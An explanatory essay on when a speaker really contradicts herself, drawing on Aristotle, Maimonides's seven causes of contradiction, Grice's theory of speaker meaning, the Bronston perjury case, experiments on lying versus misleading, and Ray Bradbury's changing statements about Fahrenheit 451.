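# Speaker meaning, intention, and whether an author's later statements contradict earlier ones

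## What counts as contradicting oneself

A person contradicts herself when she makes two statements that cannot both be true and stands by both. Lawyers, journalists, critics and people in ordinary quarrels all make this charge, because proving it shows that something the speaker said is false without having to establish which statement it was. But many pairs of statements only look contradictory. Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations* begins with a similar distinction between genuine refutations and those that only resemble them.

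If the owner of a bakery tells a customer, "The shop is open on Sundays," and a year later tells him, "The shop is closed on Sundays," she doesn't necessarily contradict herself. She may have changed her hours in between, in which case each remark was true when she made it. She does contradict herself if her second remark is "The shop is closed on Sundays, and has been ever since I bought it ten years ago." Both remarks then cover the Sundays of a year earlier, so at least one is false.

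Small changes to the story again remove the contradiction. If her brother made the first remark, the customer has a fair complaint about the bakery, but neither sibling has contradicted themselves. If she was reading the words aloud from a tourist leaflet, she did not assert them. To assert a statement is to put it forward as true and as one's own, and a person reading a leaflet aloud or speaking a line in a play does not do this.

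Perhaps she asserted both, but the first time she used "the shop" to mean the bicycle repair shop across the yard, which she also runs. Philosophers distinguish sentence meaning, which is what a sentence means by the rules of the language, from speaker meaning, which is what a speaker means by uttering something on a particular occasion. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, a diner who asks "Can you pass the salt?" means that the other person should pass it, although the sentence is only a question about whether he can. Paul Grice, the British philosopher whose theory shaped the subject, explained speaker meaning in terms of what the speaker intends to get across. He called what a speaker conveys without saying it implicature. For example, when Alice asks Bill to the cinema and he answers "I have to work", she works out that he is not coming.

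A baker who tells a customer that her shop is open on Sundays, and later that it is closed on Sundays, does not contradict herself if she meant summer Sundays the first time and winter Sundays the second. She also does not contradict herself if, a week after the first remark, she telephoned the customer to say that she had got it wrong. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, and others can fairly hold her to it whether or not she believes what she said. A retraction withdraws that commitment. If she then says the opposite, she contradicts her earlier statement in the loose sense in which any correction contradicts an error, but she does not contradict herself, because she remains committed to only one of the two statements.

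So the charge holds when five conditions hold together:

1. The same speaker made both statements.
2. She put each forward as her own.
3. The accuser takes the words in the sense she meant.
4. The contents cannot both be true, once one has fixed their times and qualifications.
5. She had not withdrawn the earlier statement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) opens its discussion with a version of Aristotle's law of non-contradiction from his *Metaphysics*, on which the same thing cannot both hold and not hold of the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. The words "in the same respect" allow for cases like Heraclitus's remark that sea water is both healthy and not healthy, since it is healthy for fish and unhealthy for people. The law covers sense, time and qualification, but it concerns things and what is true of them, not who said what. Even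 when two sentences flatly conflict, a person may not have contradicted herself, because someone else said one of them, she was not speaking for herself, or she has since taken one back.

"The bakery is open on Sundays" and "The bakery is closed on Sundays" are, strictly, contraries, meaning that they cannot both be true but can both be false. If the bakery burned down last winter, both are false. Aristotle's example is "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is well", which are both false if Socrates does not exist. In a pair of strict contradictories, such as "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is not sick", exactly one statement is true. Either kind of pair is enough for a charge of self-contradiction, but with contraries, proving one remark false does not prove the other true. "We open on some Sundays" and "On some Sundays we don't open" do not conflict. Aristotle called such pairs only verbally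 opposed.

Contradictions are harder to identify when the words are vague. In experiments reviewed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alxatib and Pelletier (2011) asked people about men of borderline height. Most accepted that such a man is "tall and not tall" but rejected "tall" and "not tall" on their own. An earlier theory by the philosopher Dominic Hyde implies the reverse. On his view, "he is tall" and "he is not tall" can each be true, since each is true on some way of making "tall" precise, but "he is tall and he is not tall" is never true. On Alice Kyburg's explanation, a cooperative speaker may prefer the contradictory-sounding phrase because "tall" or "not tall" alone would mislead.

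The disagreement matters for statements made a year apart. A baker who sells bread through a hatch for one hour on Sunday mornings might say "We are and we aren't open on Sundays", and her customers would understand her. If she instead says "open" one year and "closed" the next, she doesn't contradict herself under Hyde's theory, but the people in the experiment accepted the combined statement and not its separate halves. Borderline cases are therefore probably a weaker excuse for her than for someone who says both things together.

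### Maimonides's seven causes

Moses Maimonides, the Jewish philosopher and jurist, listed seven causes of contradiction in books at the end of the introduction to his *Guide of the Perplexed*. He wrote the *Guide* around 1190 for readers who accepted the Law of Moses, had studied philosophy, and could not see how to hold on to both. An English translation of the text is online in the Christian Classics Ethereal Library's *Introduction*. Maimonides says which kinds of book each cause occurs in. His examples come mostly from rabbinic literature: the Mishnah, an early code of law; the baraitot, teachings of the same period that its editor left out; the Gemara, the later discussion of both; and the Midrash and Aggadah, works of commentary and story.

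| Cause | Where Maimonides finds it | Condition it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The author collects other people's opinions without naming them | Mishnah, baraitot, Gemara | Same speaker |
| 2. The author changed his mind and left both opinions in | Gemara | Not withdrawn, but only in part |
| 3. Some of the language is figurative | Prophetic books | Sense meant |
| 4. The author leaves a premise unstated, or uses one word for two subjects | Prophetic books | Cannot both be true, or sense meant |
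| 5. A teacher gives beginners a rough version and the exact one later | True philosophers, the *Guide* | None cleanly |
| 6. The conflict emerges only through a long chain of inference, and the author misses it | Most authors, Midrash, Aggadah | None |
| 7. The author treats a metaphysical question in opposite ways in different places and hides the fact | Midrash, Aggadah, the *Guide*, possibly the prophets | At most, put forward as his own |

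Figurative language and unstated premises fit the conditions well. Maimonides quotes a Talmudic passage that reproaches King Solomon for contradicting his father David and for contradicting himself. Scott Michael Alexander's *Guide Introduction II Contradictions* (2017), a commentary on this part of the *Guide*, gives the verses behind the reproach. Solomon praises the dead in one place and ranks a living dog above a dead lion in another. The rabbis tried to show that the verses concern different subjects, which is the defence that Maimonides describes in his fourth cause.

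Unnamed sources are nearly as straightforward. The Gemara often asks whether the end of a passage contradicts its beginning, and answers that one rabbi said the first part and another the second. But Maimonides includes a harder case under this heading. Judah ha-Nasi, the editor of the Mishnah, gave one rabbi's opinion on one matter and another rabbi's on another, both without names because he approved of them. An editor who approves an opinion also holds it, so if two of these opinions really conflict, he contradicts himself, even though other people held them first.

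The change of mind fits less well. Maimonides describes an author who rejects his former opinion but leaves it in the book beside the new one. That author no longer believes the earlier statement, but he has not withdrawn it, and a reader who finds it there is entitled to take it as his. Some passages of the Gemara avoid this problem because somebody supplied a notice: "Rabba altered his opinion on that point." Even then, as Maimonides remarks, one has to find out which opinion came second.

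No single condition determines whether a teacher's simplification contradicts a later lesson. A physics teacher might tell beginners that the planets move in circles, then tell them two years later that the orbits are ellipses. If the class understood "roughly" in the first lesson, both lessons are true and don't conflict. If the class took the circles as exact, the teacher asserted something he knew to be false, and his best defence is that he always meant to replace it. Maimonides seems to want both defences, since he calls the early version "somewhat inaccurate" and adds that the teacher later treats the subject thoroughly, "in its right place".

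In Maimonides' sixth cause, the author really does contradict himself but fails to notice. Maimonides finds this more forgivable the more premises it takes to show the conflict, and he thinks even able writers are liable to it. But if an author forgets his first statement and plainly contradicts it in a second, Maimonides says that author's words "deserve no notice whatever".

The seventh cause has provoked the longest dispute. The Mishnah forbids anyone to expound the deepest matters, which it calls the work of the chariot, even to a single student, unless the student is wise and can reason for himself. Because a book reaches thousands of readers, Maimonides says that an author may have to treat a metaphysical question as solved one way in one chapter and the opposite way in another, and keep uneducated readers from noticing. Such an author puts both answers forward as his own but believes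 at most one of them. He still contradicts himself on the definition above, because both statements appear in the book under his name and assertion does not depend on belief. If it did, at least one of the statements would not count as an assertion, and there would be no contradiction.

Maimonides claims that any inconsistency in the *Guide* itself comes from the fifth cause or the seventh, which rules out ordinary oversight. Herbert Davidson, in a study of Maimonides that Alexander cites, doubts this and thinks Maimonides wrote the book less carefully than he wanted readers to believe. Leo Strauss, the twentieth-century political philosopher, thought readers should take great philosophers to mean what they said. Oddly, accepting what Maimonides said about the *Guide*'s method led Strauss not to take Maimonides's stated doctrine at face value. According to Philosophy Now's *The Perplexing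 Nature of the Guide for the Perplexed*, Strauss and several medieval readers before him held that Maimonides secretly agreed with Aristotle where Aristotle's philosophy was heretical.

Alexander accepts that the contradictions are deliberate but rejects the secret doctrine. He compares Maimonides to a doctor who gives different patients different pills. Following the scholar Marvin Fox, he points out that Maimonides's Arabic term for the fifth and seventh causes is looser than "contradiction" and closer to "divergence", so a good student may be able to resolve the conflicts in the *Guide*. A variant manuscript adds the sixth cause, oversight, to those at work in the *Guide*, though the standard manuscripts lack it. The variant's claim would be more believable, because Maimonides describes an oversight as a conflict that the author has not noticed, and no author can be sure that his book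 contains none.

### Changes of mind, mistakes, lies and deeds

In everyday argument, people mistake several other things for self-contradiction, including a change of mind. Changing one's mind is not in itself a contradiction, because the person need never hold both beliefs at once. It becomes a problem if she leaves the old statement uncorrected or insists that the new view is what she always said.

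A mistake is a conflict between a statement and the facts, so a single statement can be a mistake. A baker who always gives the same wrong opening hours is mistaken but consistent. A liar asserts what she believes to be false, so her words conflict with her belief, and a competent liar takes more care to be consistent than an honest person does. A witness who contradicts himself may be lying, but he may also have forgotten, and the contradiction alone isn't enough to tell which.

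If a baker announces that her shop is closed on Sundays and then sells bread on a Sunday, the sale is evidence that her announcement is false. On Aristotle's account it does not contradict the announcement, because only statements can contradict each other and selling a loaf is not normally a statement. But some actions do communicate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, in which someone asks a woman how she feels and she pulls a bottle of aspirin from her handbag. She means that she is unwell, and if she had just written to her mother that she felt fine, she would be contradicting herself. The baker would also contradict herself if she hung an "Open" sign in the window on a Sunday morning.

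### Language models as speakers

All of this assumes that one can tell who the speaker is, which is harder with a language model. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and usually train further to answer as an assistant. A company can run the same model in thousands of conversations at once. Each running conversation is an instance, with its own context, which is the text so far that the next words depend on. A persona is the character the model speaks as, set by its training or by instructions. The same model can speak as a bakery's polite assistant in one conversation and as a pirate in a game in another. If the bakery's chatbot tells a customer "open on Sundays" in one conversation and "closed on Sundays" in another, the model and the persona may be the same while the instances differ. Whether the same speaker made both statements then depends on whether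 the speaker is the model, the instance, the persona, or none of these.

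## The Bronston perjury case and what a speaker is held to have said

Samuel Bronston was the sole owner of a company that produced films in several European countries between 1958 and 1964. The company kept bank accounts abroad, and in 1962 it had 37 of them in five countries. In June 1964 it sought an arrangement with its creditors under the bankruptcy laws, and on June 10, 1966, Bronston answered questions under oath at a hearing for the creditors' benefit. Chief Justice Burger (1973) set out these facts in *Bronston v. United States*, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court.

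A lawyer asked Bronston whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he answered, "No, sir." The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

Both answers were literally true. Bronston had no Swiss account at the time of the hearing, and the company had banked in Zurich. But he had earlier held a large Swiss account of his own for about five years, and he didn't mention it. When the account came to light, prosecutors charged him with perjury. They argued that his second answer, even if literally true, implied a falsehood, and that he intended it to mislead. A jury convicted him and a court of appeals upheld the conviction, but the Supreme Court reversed it in January 1973.

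Burger assumed for the sake of argument that Bronston had wanted to mislead the lawyer, but held that he had still not committed perjury. The federal statute punishes a witness who states something he does not believe, and Bronston believed what he stated. Burger also thought that lawyers have a better remedy for evasive answers than prosecution. A lawyer who notices that a reply about the company does not answer a question about Bronston can ask again. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, an archived page from a manual for federal prosecutors, quotes the Court's remark that "it is the lawyer's responsibility to recognize the evasion". If the lawyer had asked, "Did you personally ever have a Swiss account?", Bronston could not have evaded the question with a true statement about the company's account in Zurich.

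Suppose Bronston had later said, "I had a Swiss account of my own for about five years." That would be consistent with the sentence he uttered at the hearing, since a man and his company can both have accounts, but not with what the lawyer probably took him to convey, that he had never had a personal account. A charge of self-contradiction holds only if the accuser takes the words in the sense the speaker meant. This condition usually protects speakers from overly literal readings, but it works against Bronston, because the literal reading is his best defence. The charge would therefore depend on whether he meant that he had never had a personal account, and on whether others may hold him to something he meant but did not say.

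### Grice's three clauses

Grice gave his first account of speaker meaning in 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates it with a driver at night who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car. She means that the other driver's lights are off, because she flashes hers intending three things:

1. He should believe that his lights are off.
2. He should recognise that she intends him to believe this.
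3. His recognition of her intention should be part of his reason for believing it.

The first clause names the effect that the speaker wants to have on the hearer. The second clause excludes people who want that effect but don't tell the hearer anything. For example, a murderer who drops another man's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to believe that the other man was there, but he doesn't tell the detective anything, because his plan works only if the detective never suspects his intention.

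Grice defended the third clause with the story of Herod, who presented Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod wanted her to believe that John was dead and to see that he wanted this. But Salome could see for herself that John was dead, whatever Herod intended, so Grice concluded that Herod did not mean by his gesture that John was dead. The driver with the headlights is different, because the other driver has little to go on except her evident wish to tell him something.

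Bronston could have had at least three different intentions when he answered. He may have wanted the lawyer to hear "No, only the company did", in which case he satisfied all three clauses and meant that he had never had a personal account. He may have hoped that a detail about Zurich would make the lawyer forget the question. In that case he fails the first clause, because he wanted to keep the lawyer ignorant rather than give him a belief. Or, as the company's sole owner, he may have taken "you" to include the company and answered in good faith. His words are the same in each case, so a jury would have to choose between the three on thin evidence, although juries do infer intentions in other criminal trials.

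The philosopher Stephen Schiffer argued in 1972 that Grice's three clauses count some cases as speaker meaning that should be excluded. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his example, Alice wants Bob to leave the room, so she sings "Moon Over Miami" raucously at the piano. She intends Bob to leave, to recognise that she wants him to, and to leave partly because he recognises it. But she also wants him to think, wrongly, that she is relying on the noise to drive him out and that he has seen through her. Alice satisfies all three clauses, adjusted to cover an action instead of a belief, yet it seems wrong to say she meant that Bob should leave.

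An obvious repair is to add a fourth clause, that Bob should recognise the third intention too. Schiffer replied with another example, in which Alice satisfies the fourth clause but wants Bob to think that she doesn't, and claimed that one could keep constructing such examples forever. He proposed instead that the speaker's intentions must be common knowledge. Alice and Bob must both know what she intends, both know that they both know it, and so on. This doesn't require them to think an infinite series of thoughts, only to be able to work out any step they need. Grice disagreed with this change.

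Schiffer's requirement still allows for deceit, because a liar hides the facts but wants the hearer to be in no doubt about what he means. If Bronston wanted the lawyer to take his answer as "No, only the company did", he was open about his meaning even though he was deceiving the lawyer about his bank account.

Grice revised the first clause in 1968. Under the revision, someone who makes a statement must intend the hearer to think that the speaker believes it, but need not intend the hearer to believe it too. This suits a courtroom, where a witness can mean what he says even if he expects the opposing lawyer to disbelieve it.

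### From the maxims to the implicature

If Bronston meant that he had never had a personal account, he conveyed it by implicature. Grice thought hearers can work out implicatures because they expect speakers to follow the Cooperative Principle, which is to contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. He grouped more specific maxims under four headings. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Under Quality, they should try to say what is true and not say things they lack evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant, and under Manner, they should be clear.

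The lawyer could have reached the implicature in these steps:

1. The first question was about Bronston's own accounts, so the second, "Have you ever?", was too.
2. Bronston replied about the company's account. Taken alone, this is not relevant to the question and gives less information than the question called for.
3. Bronston is cooperating, so he must think that his reply somehow answers the question.
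4. He knows whether he ever had a Swiss account, so he is not holding back for lack of evidence.
5. If he had had one, "yes" would have been true, relevant and more informative, and he would have said it.
6. He therefore believes that he never had one, and he mentions the company's account because it is the nearest thing to a "yes" that he can offer.
7. He can see that the lawyer will reason like this and does nothing to prevent it, so he is conveying that he never had a personal account.

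The third step is the weakest. Grice's examples mostly involve people with a shared goal, such as a driver who is low on petrol and a passer-by who tells him about a station around the corner. In a bankruptcy hearing, the creditors want to find money that the company's owner may want to keep. But the hearing had an accepted purpose even if Bronston didn't share it, and a witness who takes an oath at least presents himself as serving that purpose. Someone who misleads by implicature needs his hearer to assume that he is cooperating, and the Supreme Court in effect told lawyers not to assume this of a witness.

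Grice also gave a test for implicatures: a speaker can cancel them without contradicting himself. Bronston could consistently have said, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich, but I don't mean to imply that I never had one." If he had answered "Never", he could not have added "but I did have one" without contradicting himself. A different context can also cancel the implicature. If the lawyer had asked whether the company had ever banked in Switzerland, Bronston's actual reply would have implied nothing about his own accounts.

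A speaker who cancels an implicature immediately never becomes committed to it. If she instead waits a week and then says "I never meant that", she is claiming that there was nothing to retract, and hearers may not believe her. Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Saying, presupposing and implicating* with an example adapted from Grice. Mary suspects her husband of having an affair and asks her friend Susy what she thinks. Susy says only that she saw him at the cinema with a woman, though she knows the woman was his sister. Susy could have cancelled the suggestion of an affair by adding who the woman was, but when Mary finds out and confronts her, "I didn't mean to suggest that he had an affair" is a weak defence.

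### Lying and misleading

Many philosophers draw the line between lying and misleading roughly where the Court drew the line between perjury and evasion. Hall and Mazzarella (2023), in *Pragmatic inference, levels of meaning and speaker accountability*, discuss a well-known example from the philosopher Jennifer Saul. A dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows he died soon afterwards. The doctor would be lying if she answered "He's fine", but on Saul's view she would only be misleading the woman if she answered "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", which is true.

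Another philosopher, Viebahn, explains the difference by what each doctor would have to defend. If the woman asks "Do you really know he is fine?", the doctor who said "He's fine" has to answer. The other doctor can reply that she only said she saw him yesterday. Bronston could have replied in the same way. The linguist Jörg Meibauer rejects the distinction and counts a deliberately false implicature as a lie. On his view, Bronston lied under oath if he intended the lawyer to draw the false conclusion.

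Even those who accept the distinction disagree about how much a speaker says. In another of Saul's examples, a nurse holds up a bottle of heart medicine with a questioning look. A second nurse, who wants the patient to die, says "Dave's had enough", although he hasn't. Her sentence is not true or false until one adds "heart medicine", a kind of addition linguists call completion. Saul thinks she lies. In a different case, someone tells a rich, devout uncle that "Amanda and Beau got married and had children", knowing that the children came first and that the uncle would disinherit Amanda if he found out. The uncle will understand "and then had children", but the sentence is already true without "then". Linguists call an optional addition like this expansion, and Saul thinks this speaker only misleads.

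Emma Borg draws a narrower line, holding speakers strictly liable only for a minimal literal content that also excludes completions. She allows a looser, conversational liability for the rest. A court can't exclude every completion, because "No, sir" states nothing without the question it answers, and a witness who falsely says "No" can commit perjury. Borg could reply that the grammar of a short answer supplies the missing words, so a court needn't guess what the speaker meant.

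Researchers have also asked ordinary people what they count as a lie. According to Hall and Mazzarella, the results are mixed. Weissman and Terkourafi found no clear pattern across the kinds of implied falsehood they tested, while Wiegmann and colleagues found that people sometimes call a false implicature a lie. Because participants seem to understand the word "lie" differently, other researchers ask them whom they would trust or blame.

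### Whom people trust after a false implicature

Mazzarella and colleagues had participants read about two coworkers who conveyed the same false information in different ways. In one story, the participant is a supervisor who has a presentation to give and can't find the projector. Adam writes that Louis removed it and that it is at the central office. Joe writes, "Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday." The supervisor later learns that someone had misplaced the projector and that Louis had used a different one. Participants then chose which man to give a demeaning assignment and which to ask for advice about kindergartens.

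The researchers kept only participants who agreed that the implicating speaker had meant the false claim. This removed 130 of the 291 people they recruited, but nobody left in the sample could excuse Joe by saying he hadn't meant it. Of the 41 participants left in the comparison between saying and implying, 73% preferred to trust the speaker who had only implied the falsehood, as did 70% of the 50 new participants in a second experiment. Neither experiment found a significant difference in punishment. In the first, 63% gave the bad assignment to the speaker who had said the falsehood outright, and in the second, half did.

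Leaving something unstated did not always help the speaker. Some participants compared Joe with a colleague who wrote, "It was Louis who removed the projector." This sentence presupposes, or takes for granted, that somebody removed the projector. Of 39 participants in such comparisons, 77% trusted the implicating speaker over the presupposing one. People treated presupposing something about the same as saying it.

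Hall and Mazzarella used the same method to test completions and expansions. Their first study had 126 participants after exclusions, and did not specify whether the speakers were dishonest or merely wrong. In one story, a manager asks whether there is time for a focus group before a deadline, and there is not. One assistant replies "You have enough time to organize a focus group", another "You have time", and a third "A focus group is a good idea." Participants trusted the third kind of speaker more than the first two, and showed no clear preference between those.

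In their second study, with 169 participants after exclusions, the speakers had a motive to deceive. For example, two assistants want someone other than Marie to get a promotion, and mislead their manager about whether she has prepared for her interview. The implicating speaker still had an advantage over a speaker whose words needed completion, such as "Marie is ready", but no clear advantage over one who relied on expansion.

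| Study | How the other speaker conveyed the falsehood | Motive to deceive | Trusted the implicating speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazzarella and colleagues, first experiment | Said it outright | Not stated | 73% (30 of 41) |
| Mazzarella and colleagues, replication | Said it outright | Not stated | 70% (35 of 50) |
| Hall and Mazzarella, first study | Said it outright | Not stated | 74% (28 of 38) |
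| Hall and Mazzarella, first study | Left part of it to be filled in | Not stated | 69% (33 of 48) |
| Hall and Mazzarella, second study | Completion | Yes | 79% (31 of 39) |
| Hall and Mazzarella, second study | Expansion | Yes | 54% (28 of 52) |

Hall and Mazzarella were surprised that, when the speakers were deceptive, only 21% of participants trusted the one who said "Marie is ready" over the one who said "Marie is ready for the interview", although both deceived the manager about the same thing. They suggest that the shorter answer may have looked like an attempt to leave room for an excuse. If so, people sometimes think worse of a speaker for choosing words he could later explain away.

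The results support Bronston less than they appear to. In the projector story, Louis really had given a presentation, so Joe's sentence was true and Adam's was false. Participants may have preferred Joe because he had got something right, which has little to do with commitment. Hall and Mazzarella did not test the comparison closest to Bronston's case, between a deceiver who states a falsehood and one who implies it, because they expected the same result as in their first study. They also warn that people judging perjury may apply a narrower notion of what a witness said than people choosing whom to ask about kindergartens.

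### Promises and reliance

Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020) studied promises in *Commitment and communication* and reached a different conclusion. In one story from their first study, which had 255 participants, Jack has lent Ben €200 and tells him he needs it back to pay his rent by Monday. Ben answers, "Don't worry, I will definitely pay you back", and pays on Thursday. In a second version, he adds "before Monday" but still pays on Thursday. Ben does what he literally said he would do only in the first version.

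Each participant read one version of one story and rated from 0 to 5 whether the speaker owed an apology, whether they would rely on him in future, and whether he had failed to live up to his promise. The extra words made no significant difference to any of the three ratings, though the difference in the last was close to significant. Whether the listener was relying on the promise made more difference. In a third version, Ben again says "before Monday" and pays late, but Jack's rent is not due until Friday. Participants who read versions like this were more willing to rely on the speaker in future and less inclined to think he had broken his promise.

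These are promises with a missing detail, closer to "Marie is ready" than to Bronston's answer. The second study, with 294 participants, used implicatures. Thomas invites James to a party where every guest must bring food. James says "Sure, I'll be there!" and arrives with nothing. In the explicit version he also says "I'll bring some food." Again the wording made no significant difference to whether participants would rely on him or thought he owed an apology. But they were more likely to say he had broken a promise if he had said he would bring food.

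The third study used a video and a comic strip, with 310 participants. In the comic strip, a man stops his colleague from borrowing an umbrella, says he will fetch either "something" or "two umbrellas", and comes back with one. Participants thought he owed more of an apology, and had more clearly broken a promise, if he had said "two umbrellas", but they were about equally willing to rely on him either way. In the video, someone fails to watch a friend's laptop. Participants rated this similarly whether or not the promise was explicit, but reliance also made little difference there, so the video is weak evidence for either view.

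Bonalumi and colleagues conclude that people hold speakers to what they mean. The two research groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and the way they collected answers may explain part of their disagreement. Mazzarella and colleagues made participants choose between two speakers. If everyone thought Adam slightly less reliable than Joe, everyone would choose Joe, even if they would have rated the two men almost the same separately. Bonalumi and colleagues had each participant rate only one speaker, which makes slight differences hard to detect. Also, not finding a difference between explicit and implicit promises doesn't show that there is none.

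Hall and Mazzarella suggest another explanation, that the promises in the first study were enrichments (completions or expansions) rather than implicatures. This fits their own first study, in which participants showed no clear preference between a speaker who spelled out a falsehood and one who left part of it to be filled in. It doesn't cover the party or umbrella stories, but those are the ones where Bonalumi and colleagues found some effect of wording. Promises may also differ from reports. James could have brought food, whereas Joe's claim about the projector may have been a reasonable guess that turned out wrong. Reliance explains less of the gap, since the supervisor relied on Joe too.

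Both sets of results fit the view that people hold speakers to what they imply, but somewhat less firmly than to what they say, and that the difference shrinks when the hearer has made clear what he needs. The lawyer had made that clear with his first question, so by everyday standards Bronston probably committed himself to never having had a personal account. Bonalumi and colleagues treat his case as an institutional exception. In a court, as in a marriage ceremony, explicit words have a special status that they lack in everyday conversation.

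### "I didn't mean that"

Speakers accused of contradicting themselves often deny that they meant what the hearer understood. Mazzarella and colleagues begin with the example of Donald Trump, who said at a CNN town hall in March 2016 that "we're better off if Japan protects itself" against North Korea. A few days later he told Fox News that the Japanese might be better off defending themselves, "including with nukes". In June he denied having said that Japan should get nuclear weapons. The denial conflicts with his town hall remark only if we count what he suggested as well as what he said. It is much harder to reconcile with the Fox interview, although even there he said "maybe".

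Experimenters tested how well such denials work by having 387 people each read a story in which somebody broke an implied commitment. For example, a bartender says "I'll finish this cocktail and change the keg", which suggests that he will do the two jobs in that order, and then he doesn't. Some participants also read that, when a colleague confronted him, he replied that he hadn't said he would finish the drink first. The experimenters varied how much the order mattered by changing the number of customers waiting. They also repeated the speaker's exact words before asking how much he was to blame, so participants did not have to rely on memory, whereas people in real disputes often do.

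The denial reduced blame when the context made the implied meaning less important, but not when the context made it important. It also reduced blame when the speaker had conveyed the meaning by implicature, but not when the speaker had relied on an enrichment, such as reading "and" as "and then". When the meaning was important and the speaker had relied on an enrichment, the denial seems to have increased blame. The stories with implicatures had different plots from those with enrichments, which may account for some of these results. None of these factors affected how much participants said they would mistrust the speaker in future.

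Bronston's implicature was of the more deniable kind, but the question he was answering made it important, and he had a reason to mislead. Another pair of experiments tested the effect of having such a reason. In the first, 507 people read about a speaker whose answer led a listener to believe something false. In some versions the speaker had an incentive to mislead the listener, and in some the speaker later said "I didn't say that" and offered a different meaning. An incentive raised the odds of a higher blame rating by a factor of about 1.9. The denial did not significantly change blame, with or without an incentive.

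The second experiment used the same stories but asked 752 people what the speaker had meant. This time the incentive made no significant difference, but participants who read the speaker's denial were more likely to accept his new account of his words. Simply learning that the original interpretation was false also made participants more likely to think he had meant something else. People may hesitate to contradict a speaker about his own intentions, since he can always claim to know them best, but still blame him for what he led the listener to believe. If Bronston had told his creditors "I only meant the company", they might have accepted that and blamed him just as much.

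## Ray Bradbury's later account of what Fahrenheit 451 is about

Ray Bradbury's 1953 novel *Fahrenheit 451* is set in a future America where owning books is illegal and firemen burn any they find. One fireman, Guy Montag, starts reading the books instead and eventually joins exiles who memorise books to preserve them. Schools often teach the novel as a warning against censorship, and Bradbury himself wrote in 1979 that it dealt with censorship. In 2007 he told a newspaper that it was about television, and some readers thought he had contradicted himself.

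### What Bradbury said, and when

On 4 December 1956, NBC radio broadcast *Ticket to the Moon*, a documentary about science fiction. Bradbury was one of the three people who spoke most in it, according to *Voices of 1956* (Higgins, 2012). He said he had written *Fahrenheit 451* when he was worried about the United States, because "there was a threat of book burning" and people were taking books off the shelves. He wanted to show what would happen to a country that went too far in that direction. He didn't name any politician, and he thought things had improved since.

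In another remark from the 1950s, Bradbury connected the novel with broadcasting. He had seen a couple walking their dog in Beverly Hills. The woman was listening to a pocket radio through an earpiece and paying no attention to her husband. In the novel, Montag's wife, Mildred, wears a similar device and spends her days with wall-sized television screens. Bradbury said he had thought he was describing a world four or five decades away.

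In 1979 Bradbury learned that his publisher, Ballantine, had been selling a censored version of the novel, which it first produced for high schools in 1967. The editors had cut swear words and turned a drunk man into a "sick man". He responded with a Coda for a new edition, which the Cato Institute's *Censoring Ray Bradbury* reprints. He called the changes ironic because the novel "deals with censorship and book-burning in the future". He complained about a student who wanted more women in another of his books, editors who squeezed 400 stories into one school anthology, and a university that hardly dared stage his play because it had no women in it. He didn't complain about the government. "There is more than one way to burn a book," he wrote. In 1994 he said political correctness was "the real enemy these days".

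Ray Bradbury's controversial interview about *Fahrenheit 451* appeared in LA Weekly in May 2007. According to Johnston (2007), in *Ray Bradbury*, he said the novel was about how television destroys interest in reading, and he blamed the people, not the state. He said it was neither a response to Joseph McCarthy, the senator who hunted for communists in American public life in the early 1950s, nor about government censorship. He had once walked out of a class at UCLA because the students insisted that it was about censorship by the government. LA Weekly later reported that he gave the same explanation in 2009.

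Johnston paraphrased these denials. The broader claim that the novel was "never about censorship" appears only in the article's subheading, and editors often write those. But other sources quote Bradbury making similarly broad claims. ArtsJournal's *Misunderstanding The Message Of "Fahrenheit 451"* quotes him, from the Christian Science Monitor, as saying "Fahrenheit's not about censorship". It adds that he never said the novel was about censorship, but the Coda disproves this. MetaFilter's *It's not about censorship, moron* (2007) quotes him as saying "I wasn't worried about freedom" and reports that he was worried about television turning people into morons.

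### Whether the statements conflict

The Frame's *Bradbury and Censorship* (2007), a blog post from the month after the interview, includes a complaint that Bradbury was backing away from what he had written in the Coda. He doesn't seem to have withdrawn any of his statements, so the complaint is justified only if they can't all be true.

Separating what prompted a book from what the book is about removes some of the conflict. The two can differ, as when a writer loses his house in a fire and goes on to write a novel about negligent landlords. In 1956 Bradbury described what had worried him when he wrote Fahrenheit 451, while most of what he said in 2007 was about the novel's subject.

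More of the conflict disappears if "censorship" in the 2007 interview means government censorship. In the novel, Montag's chief, Captain Beatty, explains how the burning began. Films, television and sport drew people away from books, and publishers shortened the books to keep their readers. Larger audiences also included more groups who might be offended. "The bigger your market, Montag, the less you handle controversy," Beatty says. Kahan (2023) discusses this passage in *Ray Bradbury and the "Tower of Babel"*. Beatty insists that "it didn't come from the Government down", and the government ordered firemen to burn the books only later. Beatty is the villain, so Bradbury need not agree with him, but the retired professor Faber, a sympathetic character, also says that the public stopped reading of its own accord.

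Bradbury's statements therefore fit different stages of the same story. In 2007 he stressed the beginning, when people watch screens instead of reading. In 1979 he stressed the middle, when pressure groups and timid editors cut the books down, and in 1956 he stressed the burning that follows.

The novel's history also suggests that Bradbury had more than one concern from the start. In the late 1940s he wrote "Bright Phoenix", in which a librarian confronts a book-burning Chief Censor. In "The Pedestrian", from 1951, the police detain a man for taking a walk at night while everyone else watches television. Bradbury combined elements of both stories in a novella, "The Fireman", which he then expanded into *Fahrenheit 451*.

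Bradbury may not have wanted the book to have a single message. Kahan quotes a 1939 essay in which Bradbury, then a teenager, attacked readers who value literature because it teaches. Much later, commenting on *Fahrenheit 451*, he called fiction that only delivers a message "pontificating". He did want fiction to deal with ideas, and in The Nation's *What Science Fiction Teaches Us About Reality* (1953) he called science fiction "the fiction of ideas", in which a writer can set up political and moral systems and knock them down. But a writer can explore censorship and television in the same book without ranking them.

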